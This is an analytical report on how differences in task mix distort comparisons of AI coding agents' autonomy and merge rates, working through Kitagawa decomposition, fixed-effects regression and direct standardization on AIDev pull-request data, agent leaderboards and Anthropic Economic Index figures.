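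The two measures conflict on who worked alone. Of 33,596 pull requests, 22,832 are in the "purely autonomous" group and 23,200 are in the "human on both counts" group, so at least 12,436 are in both. An autonomy rate computed from co-author lines would be 98.8% for Codex and 4.1% for Devin, but much of that gap probably reflects how each product fills in its commit records.

### Reversals across task types

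*Comparing AI Coding Agents* is the AIDev study that looks most directly for distortion by task mix. Its sample is 7,156 closed pull requests from the subset, all from projects with a permissive licence and all with a review or comment from someone other than the creator. The acceptance rate, the share merged, was 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for features, 66.0% for fixes and 61.5% for tests.

The agents' task mixes also differed. Fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests and 22% to 29% of every other agent's. Features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 29.2% of Copilot's. Documentation made up 8.6% to 16.9%, depending on the agent.

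Codex had a higher acceptance rate than Devin overall, 77.9% against 61.6%, but a lower one on tests, 59.6% against 64.7%. This is a partial reversal in a single task type, and chance could easily have produced it. Devin wrote only 117 test pull requests in the subset, so the margin of error around its rate is at least 9 points in either direction. The gap on tests was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Only 6 of the study's 64 comparisons between two agents on one task type were, five on fixes and one on features.

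The partial reversal also disappears in the unfiltered data, where Codex's merge rate on tests was 84% and Devin's was 50%. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports these merge rates by agent and task type for all 33,596 pull requests.

The filter explains the change. It kept about 9% of Codex's pull requests but 47% of Devin's, because hardly anyone comments on Codex's work. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests. The filter also reversed a crude ranking. Devin was ahead of Copilot in the full subset (53.8% against 43.0%) but behind it in the filtered sample (61.6% against 68.0%). In a study of autonomy, a rule that drops pull requests in which nobody else took part would remove the cases of interest.

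The table combines counts from Rahman and colleagues with merge rates from Ehsani and colleagues. Each cell shows a task type's share of the agent's pull requests, with the merge rate in brackets.

| | Features | Fixes | Documentation | Tests | Merge rate, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 46% (81%) | 20% (82%) | 12% (92%) | 9% (84%) | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 40% (60%) | 27% (68%) | 13% (74%) | 2% (62%) | 65.2% |
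| Claude Code | 54% (57%) | 25% (57%) | 7% (75%) | 1% (50%) | 59.0% |
| Devin | 39% (54%) | 26% (43%) | 13% (71%) | 2% (50%) | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 33% (38%) | 40% (42%) | 9% (61%) | 3% (37%) | 43.0% |

No two agents show a full reversal. Leaving out reverts and unclassified changes, which total 47 pull requests, two agents can be compared on the same task type in 96 cases. The agent with the higher overall merge rate also leads within the type in 87 of them, trails in 8 and ties in 1. In each of the 8 cases where it trails, at least one agent had fewer than 60 pull requests of that type. For example, Claude Code's lead over Cursor on performance improvements depends on three pull requests.

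The condition derived above explains why. The agents' mixes differ most in their shares of fixes and features, by up to about 21 points, but each agent's merge rates on those two types are within 11 points of each other. Moving 21% of an agent's work from one type to the other would therefore change its total by at most about 2 points, and the smallest gap between neighbours in the ranking is 5 points. Copilot could not have overtaken Codex under any mix of these ten types, because its best merge rate (63%, on changes to automated build and test pipelines) is below Codex's worst (68%, on performance).

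Changes in task mix can also distort comparisons over time. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* found that Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80% while the share of features in its work grew by 9.8 points. The paper suggests that this rise understates Devin's improvement, since features are harder to get accepted. But even if every additional feature had replaced a documentation change, the 16-point difference between the two types' acceptance rates would have lowered Devin's overall acceptance rate by only about 1.6 points.

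A clearer partial reversal appears when the comparison includes people. In the first version of AIDev, which Li and colleagues restricted to repositories with at least 500 stars, Codex's acceptance rate was 65.3% and that of human developers was 76.8%. On documentation, however, Codex led 88.6% to 76.5%. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's work and only 7.8% of the humans', which raised Codex's overall rate, but not enough to match theirs. Claude Code shows the same pattern, but its 85.7% acceptance rate on documentation comes from only 14 pull requests.

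### How common full reversals are

Judging from these merge rates, full reversals are probably rare among coding agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) that also suggest reversals are rare, occurring in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. It warns that this may not carry over to real data, which researchers can divide in many ways. If each division had a 3% chance of producing a reversal, someone who tried 20 independent divisions would have about a 46% chance of finding at least one reversal. Real divisions overlap, though, and Yang and colleagues found that between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals in several real datasets were redundant, repeating others under different labels.

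Full reversals do happen when the mixes differ enough. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a higher share of confirmed cases ended in death in Italy than in China, although the share was higher in China within every age group. People with confirmed cases were much older in Italy, and age has a very large effect on the risk of dying. For an autonomy ranking to reverse in the same way, task type would need to have a large effect on autonomy and the task mixes would need to be very different. This is more likely between products for different markets than between two coding agents.

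The merge rates have two limits as evidence about autonomy. Task type could affect supervision more than it affects merging, which would leave more room for reversals. Labels such as "feature" and "fix" may also be too coarse, since each covers both trivial and very large changes. The data could therefore contain a full reversal by difficulty that doesn't show up under these labels.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset to measure something closer to autonomy, the share of merged pull requests on which nobody but the author and bots commented. This share was 79.0% for pull requests that a person submitted with an agent's help and 19.8% for human-only ones from the same repositories. The study also grouped contributors by how much of the project's existing code they had written.

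| Contributor's share of existing code | No outside feedback, with an agent | No outside feedback, human only | Merge rate, with an agent | Merge rate, human only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half of code owners | 61% | 15% | 73% | 90% |
| Lower half of code owners | 58% | 23% | 73% | 86% |
| No code in the project before | 87% | 23% | 85% | 78% |
| All contributors | 79% | 20% | 81% | 83% |

The share without outside feedback is higher with an agent in every group, so the order does not reverse. The merge rate partly reverses, because human-only work has a slightly higher rate overall but a lower one among newcomers to a project, who submitted about two thirds of the pull requests made with an agent.

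The choice of which pull requests to count as an agent's has a far larger effect. Only 1.7% of merged pull requests opened by bot accounts had no outside feedback. Part of the difference from 79.0% may come from who is recorded as the author. A comment from the person who requested the work counts as outside feedback if Devin opened the pull request from its own account, but as the author's own comment if Codex opened it under the user's name.

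Gao and colleagues did not break their figures down by task type. They suspect that people use agents mainly for easy tasks, which would make some of the 59-point gap between 79.0% and 19.8% a composition effect. Task mix is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if easy tasks passed without feedback 80 points more often than hard ones, whoever did them, the share of easy tasks would have to be 74 points higher in the work done with agents to produce the whole gap.

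## Separating task mix from behaviour within tasks

A short derivation explained why product A trailed product B overall because there were only two task types and A led by the same amount on each. Real products have many task types, and one product's lead over another varies by type. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this general case, which divides the gap between two crude rates into a part due to differences in the rates within types and a part due to differences in the mix.

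### Kitagawa's formula

Let w_A(k) and w_B(k) be the shares of type k in the two products' work, and r_A(k) and r_B(k) their autonomy rates on it. Then

R_A − R_B = Σ ½ [w_A(k) + w_B(k)] × [r_A(k) − r_B(k)] + Σ ½ [r_A(k) + r_B(k)] × [w_A(k) − w_B(k)]

The first sum, the behaviour part, is the gap in autonomy within each type, weighted by the average of the two products' shares. The second sum, the mix part, is the difference in shares, weighted by the average of the two autonomy rates. For each type, multiplying out the brackets and adding the two terms leaves only w_A(k) × r_A(k) − w_B(k) × r_B(k), so the two parts always add up to the total gap.

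| | Average share | A's lead | Behaviour part | Average rate | A's share minus B's | Mix part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick edits | 50% | +10 | +5 | 85% | −60 | −51 |
| Large refactors | 50% | +10 | +5 | 35% | +60 | +21 |
| Total | | | **+10** | | | **−30** |

A's higher autonomy on each type adds 10 points, and its larger share of refactors subtracts 30, which leaves the 20-point deficit. Only the sum of the −51 and +21 measures the effect of the mix, because a product with fewer quick edits must have more of something else.

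The formula can also compare one product at two points in time. In *Explaining the "Why"*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which an online service's success rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7% within a minute, although it rises at both data centres, from 40 of 50 requests to 45 of 50 at one and from 10 of 20 to 55 of 100 at the other. Kitagawa's formula attributes +7.6 points to the improvement within the centres and −12.4 to the shift of traffic to the second, weaker centre. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, prove a version for continuous change over time and apply it to crude death rates in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands.

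### The interaction term

An analyst could also take one product as the baseline, using its task mix to weight the gaps in autonomy within each task and its autonomy rates to weight the differences in mix. The two parts then usually don't add up to the total difference between the products. The remainder, called the interaction term, is Σ [w_A(k) − w_B(k)] × [r_A(k) − r_B(k)] when B is the baseline, and has the opposite sign when A is.

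This term is zero for A and B because A's lead is the same on both task types. It isn't zero for A and product C, which has B's task mix and is autonomous on 55% of quick edits and 30% of refactors. A leads C by 35 points on quick edits and 10 on refactors, but their crude rates are equal.

| Weights used | Behaviour part | Mix part | Interaction | Total gap, A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's mix and rates | +30 | −15 | −15 | 0 |
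| A's mix and rates | +15 | −30 | +15 | 0 |
| Averages (Kitagawa) | +22.5 | −22.5 | none | 0 |

A's advantage in behaviour is twice as large when weighted by C's task mix as when weighted by A's own, because A's biggest lead is on the type of work it seldom receives. Kitagawa's averages split the interaction equally between mix and behaviour. This is a convention, but it can be justified with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Zhou and colleagues use to divide such effects. The rule averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. If C's rates change to A's first and its mix second, behaviour accounts for 30 points. In the opposite order it accounts for 15. The average is 22.5, which matches Kitagawa's result.

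### Finer types give a different split

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the tasks. Suppose that quick edits consist of typo fixes, on which both products are autonomous 95% of the time, and small bug fixes, on which both are autonomous 70% of the time. If A's 200 quick edits include 160 typo fixes and B's 800 include 320, the overall rates are 90% and 80%, and A's lead on quick edits comes entirely from having easier ones. A's lead on refactors could have the same cause. If both products are autonomous on 60% of refactors within one file and 20% of those across several files, A's rate of 40% means that half of its refactors were within one file, and B's rate of 30% means that a quarter were.

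| Task types used | Behaviour part | Mix part |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | −20 | 0 |
| Quick edits, refactors | +10 | −30 |
| Typo fixes, small bug fixes, refactors | +5 | −25 |
| Typo fixes, small bug fixes, single-file refactors, multi-file refactors | 0 | −20 |

Every row is calculated correctly from the same 2,000 tasks. The behaviour part includes any differences between tasks that the types fail to capture, so an analyst who reports it should also report the types. Narrower types don't always help, because when they are very narrow the products have no types in common and there are no rates to compare.

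The split describes where a gap sits in the data but doesn't establish what caused it. The +10 points would be the effect of moving a developer from B to A only if the two products' tasks and users were alike within each task type, and if A's rates stayed the same when its mix changed. The mix part may also depend on the product, since people may give harder work to an agent they trust more. Zhou and colleagues likewise treat causal analysis as separate from dividing up a change.

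### Regression control for task mix

Researchers who have records of individual tasks often use regression instead. A simple model for A and B is

y = α(k) + δ × A + error

where y is 1 if the agent worked alone on the task and 0 if it didn't, α(k) is a separate baseline for each task type, and A is 1 for product A's tasks and 0 for B's. The baselines, which economists call fixed effects, absorb the differences between types, so δ compares the products only within types. Here δ is 10 points, the same as Kitagawa's behaviour part.

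The model assumes that A's lead is the same on every type. If it isn't, δ is an average of the leads that gives more weight to types in which both products have many tasks. Suppose two products have the same number of tasks, divided between two types, and one type makes up 60% of the first product's tasks and 2% of the second's. That type gets a weight of 31% in Kitagawa's formula but only about 6% in the regression. The regression also has the weakness shown in the finer-types example, because δ includes any difference between tasks that have the same label.

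A published example concerns success rates rather than autonomy rates. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. With fixed effects for the task and the kind of request, the difference fell to about 3 points, so about two of the five points were associated with what the longer-standing users asked for. Further controls for model, use case and country raised the difference to about 4 points.

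Regression can measure how well a variable predicts an outcome, while decomposition measures how much that variable contributes to a difference between two rates. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* illustrates this with poverty. Race may well help to predict whether a person is poor, yet contribute little to the change in the poverty rate between two years if the population's racial composition hardly changed. Similarly, task type could be the best predictor of whether an agent works alone and still explain none of the gap between two products with the same task mix.

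Economists have a method that combines the two. *Decomposition methods*, by Giesecke and Jann, traces it to 1973 work by Oaxaca and Blinder on the wage gap between men and women. The method fits a regression to each group, then attributes part of the gap to differences in the groups' characteristics and part to differences in their coefficients. It would suit a continuous measure of task difficulty, such as expected hours of work.

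### One published split of an autonomy gap

The June edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) divided a gap between Anthropic's own products in this way. Claude rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for autonomy, meaning how much the user left Claude to decide. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap (0.25 points) came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest (about 0.12 points) came from a different mix of outputs. The identity for crude rates holds for any average, including these average scores.

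Anthropic compares 31 types of output, such as documents, scripts and translations, and autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of them. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The choice of model doesn't explain the whole gap in autonomy, which was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Claude Sonnet. Differences between users might explain some of it, because developers who write blog posts in Claude Code may delegate more wherever they work. This split would count that difference as behaviour within tasks.

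### Comparing countries

The September 2025 edition of the Economic Index examined whether countries that use Claude more also hand over more of the work. Appel and colleagues sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in August 2025 and had Claude sort them into five patterns. They counted directive conversations and feedback loops as automation. In feedback loops, users hand over a task and give feedback as needed, so a country's automated share is a looser measure of autonomy than its directive share. They measured use per person by dividing a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, which gives 3.62 for the United States and 0.27 for India.

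Task mixes differ greatly between countries. Coding makes up over half of use in India and about a third worldwide. To control for this, the researchers multiplied each task's share of a country's use by the worldwide automation rate for that task, then summed the results. This gives the automated share the country would have if its users automated each task at the worldwide rate. They then regressed both the actual automated share and the usage index on this expected share and compared the residuals.

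Among countries with at least 200 conversations, a usage index one point higher went with an automated share about 3.1 percentage points lower. If two countries had the same expected share and the index values of India and the United States, their automated shares would differ by about 10 percentage points. The usage index accounted for 39% of the remaining variation in automation. Anthropic's web summary of the report describes the result as a roughly 3% reduction for each 1% increase in use, which doesn't match the chart. For the United States, 1% more use is 0.036 index points, which would go with a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points.

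It is unclear how much the control changed the result, because the report doesn't give the size of the association without it. The summary gives only the direction, which is also towards less automation in high-use countries. Anthropic has released data on use by country and on automation by task, so an outsider could probably estimate the size.

The control for task mix may also be weak for countries with few conversations. Anthropic's privacy filter removes any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations. In a country with 200 conversations, a task would need at least 7.5% of them to pass the filter, but the most common task worldwide in November 2025 made up only 6% of use. If the researchers used the filtered data, some countries' expected shares are based on very few tasks, and the 3.1 points still partly reflect differences in task mix.

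The direction surprised Appel and colleagues, who suggested that cultural and economic factors might explain it, or that each country's early adopters might tend to automate more. *Learning curves* found that longer-standing users delegate less and iterate more, which is evidence against the early-adopter explanation.

### The trend in automated use

The automated share on Claude.ai was 41% in January 2025, 42% in March, 49% in August and 45% in November, according to Anthropic (2026). Some of the rise between March and August comes from a change of classifier, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with the older model, the automated share was 45%, so the increase since March was 3 percentage points instead of 7.

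None of the Economic Index reports from September 2025 to June 2026 gives a numerical split of the rise in directive use into task-mix and within-task parts in its main text. The September report comes closest, stating in a footnote that task mix doesn't drive the rise because it appears across a wide range of occupational categories. This shows that behaviour changed within categories, but task mix could still have contributed.

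The published task shares put a rough limit on how much the shift between occupational groups could have raised the directive share. Between January and August 2025, the five large groups that lost share, mainly business, engineering, management and the arts, lost a total of about 9 percentage points. Even if directive use had been 50 points more common in the groups that gained share, the shift would account for about 4.5 points of the 12-point rise in the directive share. Changes in the mix of tasks within a group could add more. For example, the share of conversations about creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%.

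Task mix could matter more for the next change, between November 2025 and February 2026. Collaborative use on Claude.ai increased slightly, while coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. A shift that large could by itself produce the slight increase in collaborative use. But the average autonomy score also rose a little, so delegation increased by that measure and decreased by the share of collaborative use. The June split doesn't help explain these changes because it compares products, not dates.

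### What an outsider would need

To apply Kitagawa's formula to an autonomy trend, an outsider needs to know how many tasks of each type there were in each period and how many of those the agent did without the specified kind of human involvement. The definition of involvement, the unit being counted and the task types must stay the same across periods. If the developer changes the model that classifies the tasks, it also has to publish one period's results under both the old and new models, as Appel and colleagues did for the overall automated share. Otherwise, a change in labelling would look like a change in task mix or behaviour.

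Anthropic has published half of the data needed to separate the two effects for Claude Code. It gives the main changes in the shares of nine kinds of work over seven months, but not the monthly autonomy rate for each kind. From the shares alone, we can only estimate an upper limit on the effect of task mix. About 17 percentage points of the mix moved towards operating software, data analysis and writing, so if autonomy rates differed by at most 20 points between kinds of work, this shift could have changed the overall rate by at most about 3 points.

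The missing table would need only 63 cells, one for each of nine kinds of work in each of seven months. Each cell would hold two counts, such as all sessions and those with full auto-approval. With roughly 400,000 sessions in the study, the average cell would cover over 6,000, far more than the 15 that the privacy filter for Claude.ai data requires. The formula applies to averages, not percentiles, so analysing the unexplained fall in Claude Code's longest turns would require publishing a different measure, such as the share of turns longer than 45 minutes for each kind of work.

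## Direct standardization: one task mix for every product

Kitagawa's formula weights each gap by the average of two products' task mixes, so the weights change with every pair. A table of ten products would need 45 sets of weights, and the results could be circular, with product A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Direct standardization avoids this by applying each product's rates by task type to one shared task mix, called the standard mix. Each product then has a single adjusted rate, so the ranking is always consistent.

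Epidemiologists use the method to compare death rates between populations with different age structures. The World Health Organization introduced its current standard population in 2001. It reflects the average age structure that demographers expected the world to have between 2000 and 2025, with about 26% of people under 15 and 8% aged 65 or over. It gives every country the same weights, whether or not the country's own age structure matches it.

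The table shows the calculation for two invented countries. The WHO standard uses much narrower age bands, but two are enough to show the method.

| | Share aged 65 or over | Deaths per 1,000, under 65 | Deaths per 1,000, 65 or over | Crude death rate | Standardized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older country | 20% | 2 | 40 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| Younger country | 10% | 3 | 50 | 7.7 | 6.8 |

The younger country has the lower crude death rate, although its people die at higher rates in both age bands. With the same weights for both countries, 92% for people under 65 and 8% for the rest, the younger country's standardized rate is 0.92 × 3 + 0.08 × 50 = 6.8, and the older country's is 0.92 × 2 + 0.08 × 40 = 5.0.

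### The calculation for A and B

For agents, let s(k) be the share of task type k in the standard mix. A product's standardized autonomy rate is

S = Σ s(k) × r(k)

This is the identity for the crude rate with s(k) in place of the product's own shares w(k). In the example where the crude rates reversed the order, product A was autonomous on 90% of quick edits and 40% of large refactors, and B on 80% and 30%. With a half-and-half standard mix,

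S_A = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

S_B = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

With a half-and-half task mix, A leads B by 10 points, whereas it trails by 20 points in the crude rates. This lead equals the behaviour part from Kitagawa's formula because that mix is the average of A's (20% quick edits) and B's (80%).

The rates of 65% and 55% depend on the standard mix, and neither is a product's observed rate. If the standard mix were 80% quick edits, A would score 80% and B 70%. The calculation also assumes that each product's rates would stay the same if its users brought different tasks.

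### When the standard mix decides the winner

No standard mix can put B ahead, because A leads on both types of task. The choice matters when each product leads somewhere. Suppose that product C, with new rates, is autonomous on 95% of quick edits and 20% of large refactors, and that a new product, D, is autonomous on 80% and 45%. If quick edits have a share s in the standard mix, then

S_C = 0.95 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s) = 0.20 + 0.75 × s

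S_D = 0.80 × s + 0.45 × (1 − s) = 0.45 + 0.35 × s

C leads if 0.40 × s is greater than 0.25, which means that quick edits must exceed 62.5% of tasks.

| Quick edits in the standard mix | C | D | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.0% | 52.0% | D by 17 points |
| 50% | 57.5% | 62.5% | D by 5 points |
| 62.5% | 66.9% | 66.9% | tie |
| 80% | 80.0% | 73.0% | C by 7 points |

C's maker could publish the bottom row and D's maker the second, and both would have standardized correctly. A reader who saw only one row would not know that the ranking depends on the task mix. The underlying rates show that C suits people who mostly want quick edits and D suits people with more refactoring.

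A publisher who tries several mixes and reports the most favourable one also risks mistaking chance for a pattern. As a safeguard, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, propose using half of the tasks to pick the best workflow and search for a reweighting that weakens its lead, then fixing both choices and testing them on the other half.

Xu and colleagues tried this on 80 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools while talking to a user. With one model, a workflow that added planning and checking succeeded 3.75 points more often than the baseline on the first 40 tasks, a difference of three runs out of 80. On the other 40 tasks, the two did equally well. The search didn't find a reliable reweighting either. The best rule had a stability score of 0.37 for one model and 0.27 for the other, below the required 0.60. The researchers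 caution that the study was too small to rule out real differences. These are success rates, but the same risk applies to autonomy rates, so a publisher should fix the standard mix before calculating the results.

### Three answers from one real dataset

The pull requests that Yu and colleagues analysed show how much the choice of mix can change a real result. Pull requests with a co-author had a merge rate 26 points lower than those without, but within most of the five agents, those with a co-author had the higher rate. Standardizing this comparison means treating the two groups of pull requests as the products and the five agents as the task types. The outcome is a merge rate, not an autonomy rate.

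| Standard mix of agents | Codex's share | Merge rate with a co-author | Merge rate without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (crude rates) | n/a | 53.8% | 79.8% | −26 |
| All pull requests | 65% | 69.6% | 61.2% | +8 |
| Those with a co-author | 2% | 53.8% | 21.9% | +32 |
| Those without a co-author | 94% | 77.1% | 79.8% | −3 |
| Equal weight for each agent | 20% | 61.5% | 45.6% | +16 |

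Each standardized difference is a weighted average of the same five gaps. Copilot and Devin, which have by far the largest gaps, get the most weight when the mix comes from pull requests with a co-author, while Codex, whose gap is slightly negative, gets the most when it comes from those without one.

Sampling error can't explain the gap between +32 and −3. If the pull requests are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for +32 and 5 points for −3, so the −3 can't be distinguished from zero. The −3 also depends almost entirely on the roughly 260 Codex pull requests that had a co-author, because they are weighted to represent 94% of the mix.

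The three figures measure different things because they use different mixes. The +32 compares the merge rate of pull requests that had a co-author with the rate expected from the same agents' results without one. The −3 makes the reverse comparison for pull requests that had none, and the +8 averages over both groups. The +32 is the relevant figure for whether co-authors made a difference where people used them, to the extent that any of these figures can show that.

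Standardizing by agent removes only the distortion due to the mix of agents. Excluding unfinished drafts from Copilot's pull requests without a co-author raises their merge rate from 6.2% to 13.3%, which alone would lower the +32 to about +29. Controls for repository and number of commits reduced the gaps within agents much further.

### Task types with little or no data

A standardized rate includes r(k) for every task type with a positive weight. If a product never received a task of one of these types, its r(k) for that type is zero divided by zero, so its standardized rate is undefined. An analyst can therefore compare products only within their common support, the task types that all of them received.

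Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, ran into this problem with AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent attempts that experts judged as successes or failures. Huang analysed 1,302 attempts by four agents on four groups of tasks. Llama 3.3 had no attempts in one group, VisualWebArena, so a comparison of all four agents had to exclude that group. Weighting the other three groups equally left the ranking unchanged but lowered every agent's success rate.

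| Agent | Crude success rate | Standardized over three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.1% | 15.4% |

Dropping a task type can put some agents at a disadvantage. GPT-4o had the highest success rate on VisualWebArena, but the restriction removed that group because another agent had no data there. A comparison of only the three agents with data could have kept it. Publishers of autonomy rates would face the same choice between dropping a task type and dropping an agent if, for example, one coding agent never deployed software and the others did.

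A type with very few tasks is harder to notice, because the formula still produces a number. Suppose a product had 995 quick edits and 5 large refactors, and the agent worked alone on 2 of the 5 refactors. Its rate on refactors is 40%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 5), or 22 points. If refactors have a weight of one half, the standardized rate has a standard error of about 11 points. The crude rate from the same 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 1 point. If the agent had worked alone on 3 refactors instead of 2, the standardized rate would have been 10 points higher.

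The general formula for the standard error is

SE² = Σ s(k)² × r(k) × [1 − r(k)] / n(k)

A small n(k) adds the most error when the standard mix gives that type a large weight. The product would need about 150 refactors to bring their contribution to the error down to 2 points. The formula also fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If the agent had worked alone on none of the 5 refactors, the formula would give an error of zero for that type, although five tasks are too few to establish a rate of 0%.

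The effective sample size also measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted tasks that would give about the same precision, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared task weights. Here each refactor has a weight of 10% and each quick edit about 0.05%, so the 1,000 tasks have an effective sample size of about 20. Xu and colleagues check this number before accepting a reweighting. In their own study it was near 20 after reweighting, which they say left little power to detect effects of practical size.

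An analyst with little data on a task type can merge it with another type, which brings back some of the composition effect, or choose a standard mix that gives it less weight. Indirect standardization avoids the problem because it compares a product's total with an expected count and doesn't use the product's own rates by type.

With enough data, direct standardization brings success rates closer to their true values. Huang simulated four agents whose tasks fell into four groups with shares of 45%, 30%, 5% and 20%, and used equal shares as the target mix. The crude success rates missed the true values by 1.84 points on average. Standardization reduced the error to 1.28 points, and a regression-based version reduced it to 1.39. Much of the remaining error comes from sampling, which reweighting can't remove.

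### Leaderboards with a different standard mix

SWE-bench Verified, one of the leaderboards Huang studied, asks agents to resolve 500 real issues from 12 software repositories. Every submission attempts the same 500, so there is no composition effect to remove. The mix is still a choice, since some repositories supply many more issues than others. Huang therefore recalculated the success rates with equal weight for each repository.

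Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus tied for first on crude success rate, at 79.2%, but fell to 76.8% with equal weights. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 78.0% and took first place. The 95% intervals around these standardized rates are 69.0% to 83.3% and 69.4% to 84.6%, respectively, so we can't tell from these data which submission is better under the new mix.

Huang counts a lead as real if the 95% interval for the standardized gap excludes zero and the gap is at least 2 points. Otherwise, the pair is unresolved. The table gives the results for five leaderboards, each restandardized with equal weights.

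| Leaderboard | What has equal weight | Largest change in a success rate | Unresolved pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 repositories | 12.0 points | 39 of 45 |
| DataAgentBench | datasets | 9.2 points | 10 of 28 |
| AgentRewardBench | 3 groups of tasks | 5.1 points | 2 of 6 |
| Open Agent | benchmarks | 2.7 points | 0 of 66 |
| tau2-bench | 3 service domains | 2.2 points | 6 of 6 |

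The SWE-bench pairs come from the ten submissions with the highest crude rates, and the Open Agent pairs come from the top twelve. Open Agent publishes only benchmark totals, so its results rest on a coarser stability check that doesn't include errors from individual tasks. Huang concludes that reweighting and sampling error leave close comparisons unresolved more often than they reverse them. Only one of the 45 SWE-bench pairs changed in a way that met the rule, and a stricter interval that accounts for all 45 comparisons resolved none.

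Autonomy rates from products with millions of sessions would have far smaller sampling errors, so changing the standard mix is more likely to produce a clear reversal there. Amplifying's samples are much smaller, with roughly 38 pull requests per product, so splitting them into even five task types would leave about 8 in each.

### How far the mix would have to move

Huang also offers a measure of how much a lead depends on the standard mix, called the sign-flip radius. It is the smallest change in the mix that would erase the lead, calculated by adding up the absolute changes in all the task types' shares. Each point taken from one type is added to another, so the radius is twice the share of tasks that moves.

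With a half-and-half mix, D leads C by 5 points. The lead disappears when quick edits reach 62.5% of tasks, so 12.5% of all tasks have to move from refactors to quick edits. The radius adds the changes in both shares, which gives 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. A leads B on both task types, so the radius for that pair is infinite. With 80% quick edits, C leads D, and the radius is 0.35.

The same calculation works for merge rates by agent. Starting from the overall mix, pull requests with a co-author lose their 8-point advantage if about 19% of the mix moves to Codex, first from Copilot and then from Devin (a radius of about 0.38). This raises Codex's share from 65% to 84%, a large change that still leaves it below its 94% share among pull requests without a co-author.

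Huang notes that the radius has no probabilistic meaning. A reader can't tell from a radius of 0.25 whether a shift of that size is likely, and an infinite radius holds only for the observed rates and the chosen task types. A's lead could reverse if someone split quick edits into narrower types. But printing the radius beside a ranking would still help readers distinguish leads like A's from leads like D's.

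### Claude.ai and the API on the same tasks

Researchers have also been able to standardize a measure of autonomy since Anthropic released the data behind its Economic Index. One release covers about 2 million conversations from a week in February 2026 and assigns them to tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The data include both Claude.ai and the API.

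The directive share was 58% on the API and 33% on Claude.ai, a gap of 25 points. Companies and chat users bring different work, so task mix could explain the gap. The two services share 1,416 tasks, and for 258 of them the data contain a full breakdown of how people collaborated with Claude. Averaged over those 258 tasks, the directive share was 56% on the API and 29% on Claude.ai.

| | API | Claude.ai | Gap |
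|---|---|---|---|
| Directive share, all conversations | 58% | 33% | 25 points |
| Directive share, average over 258 shared tasks | 56% | 29% | 27 points |
| Learning share, all conversations | 4% | 22% | −18 points |
| Learning share, average over 258 shared tasks | 14% | 34% | −20 points |

The gap grew by 2 points on the shared tasks, but it would have shrunk if task mix explained most of it. People delegate more through the API than in chat even when the tasks have the same label. This is consistent with how the API works, since a program that calls it usually sends a complete instruction and takes the result, with nobody present to reply.

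The 258 shared tasks are a selected group, however. Conversations in which people use Claude to learn something make up 4% of API use overall but average 14% on the shared tasks, and on Claude.ai the share rises from 22% to 34%. Either the tasks with complete records involve more learning than the rest, or weighting every task equally gives more influence to rare tasks in which learning is common. In both cases, the comparison uses a task mix that differs from the actual traffic of either service. It also can't cover work that reaches only one of them, such as a company's automated processing of its own records, where task mix could matter most.

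The task labels are also broad. A student's question and one of thousands of identical requests from a program can fall under the same O*NET task. Finer labels could move some of the 27 points from behaviour to task mix. Finally, a model assigned both the tasks and the collaboration patterns, and the data cover only one week. Given these limits, task mix could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

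### Choosing a standard mix for agents

AI agents have no counterpart to the WHO standard population. One candidate is pooled traffic, the combined task mix of all the products being compared. It reflects what people ask agents to do, but it gives the largest product the most influence over the standard. In the AIDev data, for example, a pooled mix would be close to Codex's own, so the adjustment would hardly change Codex's rate but would change the smaller products' rates much more.

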